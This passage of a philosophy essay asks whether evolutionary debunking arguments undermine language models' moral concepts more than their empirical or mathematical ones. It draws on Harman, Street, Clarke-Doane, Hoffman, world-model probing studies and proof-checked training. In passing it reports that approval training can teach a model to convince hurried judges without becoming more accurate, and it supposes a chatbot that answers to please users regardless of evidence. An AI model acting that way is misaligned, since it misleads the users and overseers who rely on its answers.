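| Moral claim, only injuries kept | Recovers at least partly | Follows the rewritten text |
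| Rule of etiquette | Follows the rewritten text | Follows the rewritten text |

The two accounts differ in their predictions only when the remaining text about flogging servants describes just the injuries. Even then, if a model judged the flogging wrong, the result would be open to dispute. Elsewhere in the text, writers still condemn people who beat their dogs or wound their neighbours. A model could learn from them that people call inflicting pain wrong, and extend this to servants. The rival account allows this kind of generalisation from human opinion. Researchers could reduce the problem by rewriting whole families of moral claims, but they couldn't eliminate it. A model that had never read a condemnation of anything would not have learned to use the word "wrong" in a moral sense, so its failure to condemn flogging would not be evidence for either account.

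A failure to recover would be a clearer result, but it would count against only some realists. Copp and other naturalists think wrongness consists in facts that have observable effects. They should therefore expect a model with plenty of evidence about those effects to move towards the right verdict, provided it has enough examples to connect the word "wrong" with them. If the model's verdict on bleeding recovered but its verdict on flogging didn't, however much evidence of injury the researchers added, that connection would look weak. The result wouldn't count against Enoch or Scanlon, who never claimed that moral truth leaves detectable traces and whose theories predict the same result as the debunker's. The experiment could show that the model's verdicts are insensitive to suffering, or to some other natural fact, but concluding that they are insensitive to moral truth would require a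 moral theory.

A corpus large enough to teach subtle moral distinctions is too big to rewrite by hand, and a model that rewrote it would bring its own morals, as Mistral-7B may have done with the thirteenth century. Yakura and colleagues propose something easier to build. They would continue training one model with a 1930 cut-off towards 1950 on two records, one with the Second World War and one without it. They point out that researchers would have to construct the record without the war, since nearly all text from those years refers to it, and could not confirm how people would have written. They want to study how people respond to the models, but a debunker could ask whether the two models disagreed about the persecution of minorities. If only the model that had read about the war condemned it firmly, its condemnation would depend on what happened to be in the record. A realist would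 answer that the war was evidence, and that people who have read about the camps are in a better position to judge.

### One species wrote all the text

Suppose researchers overcame these obstacles and trained dozens of models on different bodies of writing. If the models disagreed about morality, the debunker could argue that a model's moral concepts depend on which texts it happened to be trained on. But the models would disagree about physics too. A model trained only on texts from before 1850 would have no information about relativity, and this is no reason to doubt relativity, because we can point to observations that were made later. A realist needs a similar explanation of why some moral sources are better than others. She has a good one for the Polish newspapers, whose columns relied on false claims about Jews that anyone could have checked and left out what Jews said about themselves.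 When two bodies of writing don't differ in their factual accuracy or in whose views they leave out, she will find it harder to explain why one is better without assuming the moral view she wants to defend.

The epistemic safety of a model's verdicts depends on which texts engineers could easily have trained it on. Levine and colleagues remark that modern models are all closely related, because they learnt directly or indirectly from the web. A company that trained its model again next year would probably use much the same text. The model's verdicts on slavery would then be stable, whatever verdicts a model trained on text from 1850 would give, but that stability would come from the shared training text.

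Agreement between a model trained on Classical Chinese and one trained on Victorian English might encourage realists. It would be harder to dismiss than agreement between two modern chatbots, since the writers of the two bodies of text had read few of the same books. But all of those writers belonged to one evolved species. Natural selection gave them all tendencies to protect their children and return favours, so Street would predict that the models agree about those things. If someone thinks agreement has a 90 per cent chance if people track moral truth, and an 85 per cent chance if natural selection alone explains their values, then finding it should multiply her odds on tracking by only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06.

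No texts exist from a species that evolved differently from us. Engineers could have a model write the literature of Street's lion-like people and train another model on it, but that literature would still draw only on what the first model had learnt from human writing. Simulated creatures that learnt to live together without any human text would provide a more independent test. If they too came to punish cheats and repay help, Copp could take it as a sign that morality is based on needs that any society has. Street could reply that repaying help is useful to such creatures, and that her explanation already appeals to usefulness.

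Agreement on a principle that natural selection would not have favoured would be more surprising. Universal benevolence is the obvious candidate, and De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute it to reason on these grounds. Suppose that models trained separately on Chinese, Polish and English writing, when pressed to be consistent, all gave strangers more weight than most of the writers had. Debunkers could not easily explain this by kin selection or reciprocal altruism. They would have to show either that the idea had spread between the traditions, for instance through missionaries and merchants, or that consistency pushes any creature that already cares about a few others towards caring about more. Researchers could check the first possibility by looking for borrowed passages and removing them. The second would mean that reasoning widens evolved concern, which a realist may welcome.

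## Does the argument also undermine trained mathematical and empirical concepts?

Models trained on different text would disagree about physics as well as morality, and hardly anyone thinks that this discredits physics. A debunker who rejects a model's moral concepts because of how it acquired them therefore has to explain why the same reasoning does not undermine its other concepts. Otherwise the argument overgeneralises. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* quotes Joyce as conceding that an argument against moral beliefs would be reduced to absurdity if the same logic made it unjustified to believe that 1 + 1 = 2.

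### A burning cat and a proton

The best-known attempt to find a difference is about explanation. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, imagines that you turn a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman counts this as an observation, because all observation depends on prior beliefs. Even to see that children are burning a cat, you have to know what children, cats and petrol are.

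He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain her thought by assuming that a proton caused the trail and the trail reflected light into her eyes. If her training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence of one. To explain your thought about the children, we have to assume that they burnt the cat and that you have a certain moral sensibility. Adding that the act was wrong seems to explain nothing further. A lecture handout from Harvard University (2022) gives the rule behind the comparison, which is that one thing is evidence for another only if the other is part of its best explanation.

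Harman's contrast between scientific and moral observations also applies to a language model, but indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. The model writes "proton" after a description of a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, and "wrong" after a description of children setting a cat on fire, because people used those words in similar contexts. People wrote "proton" partly because protons had left such trails. If Harman is right, we can explain why they wrote "wrong" by citing what happened to cats and how people felt about it, without assuming that it was actually wrong.

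The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon denied that moral and scientific observations differ in this way, because he thought that moral facts do explain things, according to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). To test this, we can ask whether you would still have thought the act was wrong if it hadn't been. Peped's *Summary* of his reply distinguishes two ways to read the question. On the first, the act would presumably have been a different one, such as dousing a cat whose fur was already on fire, and you wouldn't have condemned it. So the wrongness seems to affect your judgment. On the second, the act is the same but our moral assumptions are wildly mistaken, and you would still have condemned it. But the same is true in physics. If the physicist's theory were wildly mistaken and trails did not indicate protons, she would still have "observed" a proton. Sturgeon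 concludes that Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

This reply seems right about a single observation, but the two cases differ over time. A physicist with a badly mistaken theory of vapor trails will go on to predict how they should bend in a magnetic field, and the predictions will fail. People who wrongly believe that burning cats is acceptable can go on doing it without any of their predictions failing, since they may already know exactly how much the cats suffer. So Harman's contrast is more convincing as a claim about what corrects our mistakes than as a claim about what explains a single thought.

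Harman also considers whether ethics might be like mathematics, since nobody can perceive the number 12 either. He answers that physicists rely on mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations support mathematics indirectly, but physicists never seem to need moral principles for their explanations.

### One lion on the left and one on the right

Joyce thinks mathematics is safe from evolutionary debunking because we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. Suppose a creature is hiding in a bush, with one lion waiting to the left and another to the right. It will stay where it is if it thinks that one and one make two, but it will walk out and die if it thinks that they make zero. The creature that stays seems to survive because one and one really do make two.

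Clarke-Doane thinks this confuses arithmetic with logic. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, which a mathematical realist thinks exist independently of us. The survivor only needed to be right about the lions. If there is a lion on the left and no other lion there, a lion on the right and no other lion there, and neither is in both places, then there is a lion and a different lion, and no other lion in either place. This is a truth of logic that doesn't refer to numbers and would hold even if numbers didn't exist. So the belief about numbers would have been just as useful if it had been false, which is what Joyce says of moral beliefs.

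Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that a truth about lions can't explain why the belief also helps with cliffs and berries. Clarke-Doane suggests several repairs, such as a logical pattern with a blank in place of "lion". He admits that another, a stronger logic that generalises over all properties, may be as hard to account for as arithmetic.

Clarke-Doane also argues that Joyce's defence would not be enough even if it worked. Every logical truth follows from any explanation, so the explanation of our logical beliefs trivially implies that they are true, but nobody would think this explains how we come to be good at logic. Clarke-Doane distinguishes the question of whether we have evidence for our mathematical beliefs from the question of why those beliefs match the mathematical facts. Harman's point about physics may answer the first question. It doesn't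 answer the second, because physicists' success with mathematics doesn't explain what connects their beliefs with numbers. Street's complaint is about an unexplained match, so it applies to realists about numbers too, as Clarke-Doane had already concluded in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012). He thinks that whether the complaint defeats our moral or mathematical beliefs depends on modal security, the principle that evidence can undermine a belief only by casting doubt on its sensitivity or safety.

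It doesn't follow that moral and mathematical realism stand or fall together. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a summary of his 2020 book, Clarke-Doane (2024) denies that they do. His example is the Axiom of Choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Mathematicians can accept or reject it without contradiction. He compares it to the parallel postulate, which is part of Euclid's geometry but not of others. As pure mathematics, these geometries aren't rivals, since each describes its own kind of space. If mathematical reality contains something that fits each consistent answer, it's no surprise that our beliefs match some part of it.

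A person deciding whether to report a colleague can't settle the matter in this way, because she will either do it or not. Clarke-Doane infers that practical questions are objective in a sense in which mathematical ones aren't, but only because practical questions aren't about facts. Moral realists will reject the claim that practical questions aren't about facts, but the earlier part of his argument still leaves them worse off than mathematical realists, who can escape the coincidence by supposing that there are plenty of mathematical facts. Supposing the same about moral facts wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

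### Reasons for belief

To accept that natural selection shaped our values, we have to treat fossils and genes as reasons to believe it, and natural selection presumably shaped our sense of what counts as a reason for belief too. Many of Street's critics think this refutes her because they find it crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes, but Street accepts that view. Harvard University's teaching handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out her argument and an objection to it.

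Street distinguishes the claim that the moon's lack of water makes life there unlikely from the claim that this is a reason to believe there is none. She suggests that part of having a belief about a claim is treating whatever bears on its truth as a reason. Someone might agree that life on the moon is unlikely but count only amusing considerations as reasons. On her account, this person has no belief about life on the moon, whatever they say, and so has not made a mistake about their reasons for belief. Street concludes that nobody can be badly wrong about what counts as a reason for belief, and that truths about such reasons therefore depend on our attitudes.

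The handout objects that Ben could still have a genuine belief about reasons. If an eminent philosopher tells him that evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe anything, he may treat her word as evidence and accept the claim for that reason. By Street's own standard he believes it, and he is wrong, so people can be mistaken about reasons for belief. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) also defends realism about such reasons and argues that neither side of Street's dilemma poses much of a problem for it.

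Street's account oddly implies that approval training could leave a chatbot with fewer beliefs, though she doesn't discuss this. If a chatbot answered some kind of question with whatever would please the user, regardless of the evidence, it would be in Ben's position and have no beliefs on that subject.

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, thinks that Street combines two separate arguments. The first depends on evolution, and he thinks realists can answer it fairly easily with third-factor explanations. The second raises one of the hardest problems in philosophy, how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without using them. He says that evolution adds little to this old problem. He also says that giving up realism doesn't solve it, since Street relies on intuitions about good explanations and the importance of tracking truth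 when she argues against realists.

Street does have a way of protecting perception. She contrasts two arguments for trusting our eyes. In one, I see six chairs and a table, note that evolution gave me the ability to see them, and conclude that the ability is reliable. In the other, I note that objects of that size can injure or feed an animal, that animals which detected them accurately therefore left more descendants, and that I descend from such animals. Both rely on perception, but Street thinks only the argument about injury and food gives me a reason to trust it, because it explains how the objects made accurate perception useful. She puts third-factor explanations in the same class as the argument about chairs. Berker replies that if this discredits them, it also discredits her constructivism, since she has to assume a claim about what our reasons depend on.

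### Does natural selection favour accurate perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman rejects even the argument about injury and food. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem to argue that natural selection usually favours perception that hides the structure of the world.

Suppose pools of water vary in saltiness from 0 to 100, and an animal does best at about 50 and dies at either extreme. It can see only two colours. One such animal sees red below 50 and green above, so its colours record which pools are saltier. Red and green pools are equally good for it on average, so the colours don't help it choose. Another animal sees green between 25 and 75 and red everywhere else. It chooses well, although it can't tell the freshest pools from the saltiest.

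The theorem compares two strategies that receive the same signals. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses by the payoff of that state. The "fitness" strategy chooses by the average payoff that goes with the signal. If an animal has *n* possible perceptions, and we treat all payoff functions as equally likely, the probability that the fitness strategy does strictly better is at least

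(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1)

This is 0.8 for 11 perceptions and 0.98 for 101.

Critics have questioned the assumptions. In most possible payoff functions, the payoff varies randomly as the world changes, whereas a pool that is slightly saltier than another is usually about as good to drink. The losing strategy is also a poor version of seeking the truth, because it keeps only its best guess. An animal that remembered how probable each state was, and used this to calculate its average payoff, would make the same choices as the fitness strategy. Animals also have more than one goal, and one that can't tell fresh pools from salty ones will have trouble when it needs salt. Berke and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated evolving perceivers and found that accurate perception won as the number of goals increased.

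Others object that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, since biologists learnt about evolution by observing animals. He answers that he needs only the mathematics of selection, which the theorem does not cast doubt on. That answer is weaker if Clarke-Doane is right about mathematics.

The objection about goals matters most for trained systems. A network trained for one narrow task may do well with a distorted picture of the world, as the thirsty animal does. But predicting all kinds of human text is more like having thousands of goals, so we should expect training on that task to reward accuracy about many ordinary facts.

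### Board games, streets and planets

Researchers have looked for such accuracy in small networks whose subject matter they understood completely. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learnt to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Probes trained to read the contents of each square from the network's activity were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the network's record of a square, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that probes could recover the rough latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2, which had learnt about them only from text.

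Later studies were less encouraging. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the answers implied, it contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1 per cent of the real streets also cut the networks' accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

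A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which anyone who understood the paths through Newton's law could have worked out. It did badly, and the formula that best fitted its answers changed with the sample of solar systems and made no physical sense. They also adapted Othello networks to draw the board, and these often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board.

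This is what a debunker would predict of any trained concept. Training rewarded the Othello networks for legal moves, and they learnt as much about the board as legal moves required. So step 2 of the transposed argument also applies to empirical concepts, and a model can predict well without grasping the underlying law. But these networks were small, and their failures don't show what a model trained on physics textbooks has learnt about gravity.

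Empirical concepts differ from moral ones in that we can test them for distortion against answers we know to be right. Vafa and colleagues could do this by closing a street or asking for a force. Yu and colleagues found moral directions with a method much like the one Li and colleagues used to find the Othello board, but nobody could compare the moral directions with anything except human opinion.

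### Learning mathematics from a proof checker

In mathematics, engineers can reward a model without relying on anyone's opinion. They write a statement in a formal language such as Lean. The model proposes the steps of a proof, a small program checks each one, and training reinforces the steps that led to a complete proof. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a second system for geometry together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

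Prediction training rewards a model for reproducing a published false proof that reads well, and Krestnikov found that such training gives the truth no advantage over one consistently applied false rule. Approval training may reward the proof too, because Wen and colleagues found that such training taught a model to convince hurried judges without making it more accurate. Training with a formal proof checker doesn't reward the false proof, however many people believe it. So readers have a reason, independent of the model's training and fluency, to trust a formally checked proof.

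That reason has limits. A checker shows that a statement follows from the axioms, not that the axioms are true. Lean's standard axioms include a version of the Axiom of Choice, and a proof that uses it won't persuade anyone who rejects that axiom. A checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

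Both limits would matter more in ethics. The obedient model's engineers could adopt as an axiom that everyone must obey the authorities, and a checker would then confirm that the soldier must burn the village. Mathematicians who dislike an axiom can study what follows without it, and nobody suffers, but the villagers could not protect themselves by rejecting the obedience axiom.

### What corrects each kind of concept

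The subjects therefore differ less in how models acquire concepts than in what can later correct them. The comparison below is a reconstruction. It includes etiquette as a subject where opinion determines what is true.

| Subject | Human text | Human approval | Prediction of events | Proof checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical facts | Corrects errors that conflict with other text | Corrects errors that raters notice | Corrects errors directly, as when a route fails | Checks only the calculations |
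| Mathematics | Corrects scattered errors, but not a consistent false rule | May reward a convincing false proof | Helps indirectly, as when a bill doesn't add up | Corrects the derivation, but not the axioms |
| Etiquette | Largely settles the matter | Largely settles it for the raters' own community | Reveals who takes offence | Has little to check |
| Morality | Corrects eccentric views, but not a shared bias | Does the same, and may favour the listener | Corrects claims about consequences | Exposes contradictions, but not false principles |

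In morality, nothing corrects a false view as a whole. This gives the debunker the difference needed between moral concepts and mathematical or empirical ones, but it is a difference of degree. Nothing corrects the axioms of mathematics either, though if Clarke-Doane is right, we can accept this because rival axioms needn't compete.

The debunker can't conclude that there is a shared moral error just because one would go uncorrected. But someone who trusts a model's ethics mostly has to trust the people it learnt from, whereas someone who trusts its physics can point to tests that the physics might have failed.

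### Are the checkable parts of morality enough?

Many moral mistakes rest on factual ones. For instance, few people would have condoned burning supposed witches if they had known that nobody has magical powers. Engineers can test whether a model gets such facts right.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to lock up its homeless people at night. How many crimes this would prevent and what it would do to the people inside are factual questions, while whether a slightly safer town justifies taking away their freedom is a moral question. If a model gets each factual question right 80 per cent of the time and weighs the two answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, and these are independent, it gets all three right about 45 per cent of the time. Correcting every factual error would raise this to 70 per cent, and no further testing of the facts could raise it more. That is a large gain, but the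 debunker is questioning how the model weighs the answers, which these corrections don't change.

We can also check consistency, but Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that this helps as much in ethics as elsewhere. Truths about geography fit together, so a model that has read that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris. If it has read something false, that will eventually conflict with the rest. The model can thus fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes in it.

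According to pluralists about value, whom Queloz follows, moral truths don't all fit together like this. Liberty and equality can require incompatible things without either requirement being a mistake. A conflict between two beliefs about geography makes us less confident in both until we find the error, whereas a conflict between two values requires us to judge which matters more in this case. The value we override still matters, which is why we may regret what we did, apologise or offer compensation. If this is right, a conflict in a model's moral training text isn't necessarily a sign of error, and the rest of the text won't reliably fill the gaps.

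Queloz warns that if moral truths conflict, filtering for consistency will remove some of them. He cites researchers who extracted moral requirements from a model's training data and kept only a consistent set. Sorensen and colleagues built a system called Kaleido to keep the conflicts. Given a description such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates 100 considerations, discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores how relevant each remaining one is and whether it supports or opposes the act. Queloz thinks this can usefully remind people of things they had overlooked. But Kaleido was trained on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties written by GPT-4, so its relevance score measures how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration, not how much the consideration matters.

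His argument leaves room for some checks. He claims only that moral truth is partly unsystematic, and much of it seems orderly enough for a model to extend to new cases. A model trained on condemnations of burning cats but none of burning hamsters can still infer that burning hamsters is wrong. Pluralists can also condemn the inconsistency of a model whose verdict on a quarrel favors whoever describes it, since their view that values can conflict in a quarrel doesn't imply that the right verdict depends on who tells the story.

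Queloz says we should not be surprised that moral truth is unsystematic if we regard it as a product of cultural history, and that anyone who thinks it forms a neat system owes an explanation. But if history produced moral truth, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, and a realist in Street's sense will deny this. A realist could still be a pluralist, but she would need another reason, perhaps the experience of regret. A debunker will then ask where our tendency to feel regret came from. Utilitarians, who think there is a single standard, will say that conflicts among our values are the errors we should expect natural selection to leave.

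Queloz also thinks that part of moral deliberation belongs to the person who acts. Even if a model listed everything relevant and weighed it as she usually does, she would still have to decide whether to act on its answer, and that question is hers in a way that a question about Paris is not. The more values conflict, the more she has to settle by her own judgement of what is important. Muriel Leuenberger used this idea to argue against AI advisers tailored to one person, and Queloz replies to her in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025). His view doesn't imply that the person's judgement is more accurate than the model's. But she will know how the decision turned out, and may regret it and choose differently next time, whereas the model will learn about it only if she writes it down and engineers train the model on what she wrote.
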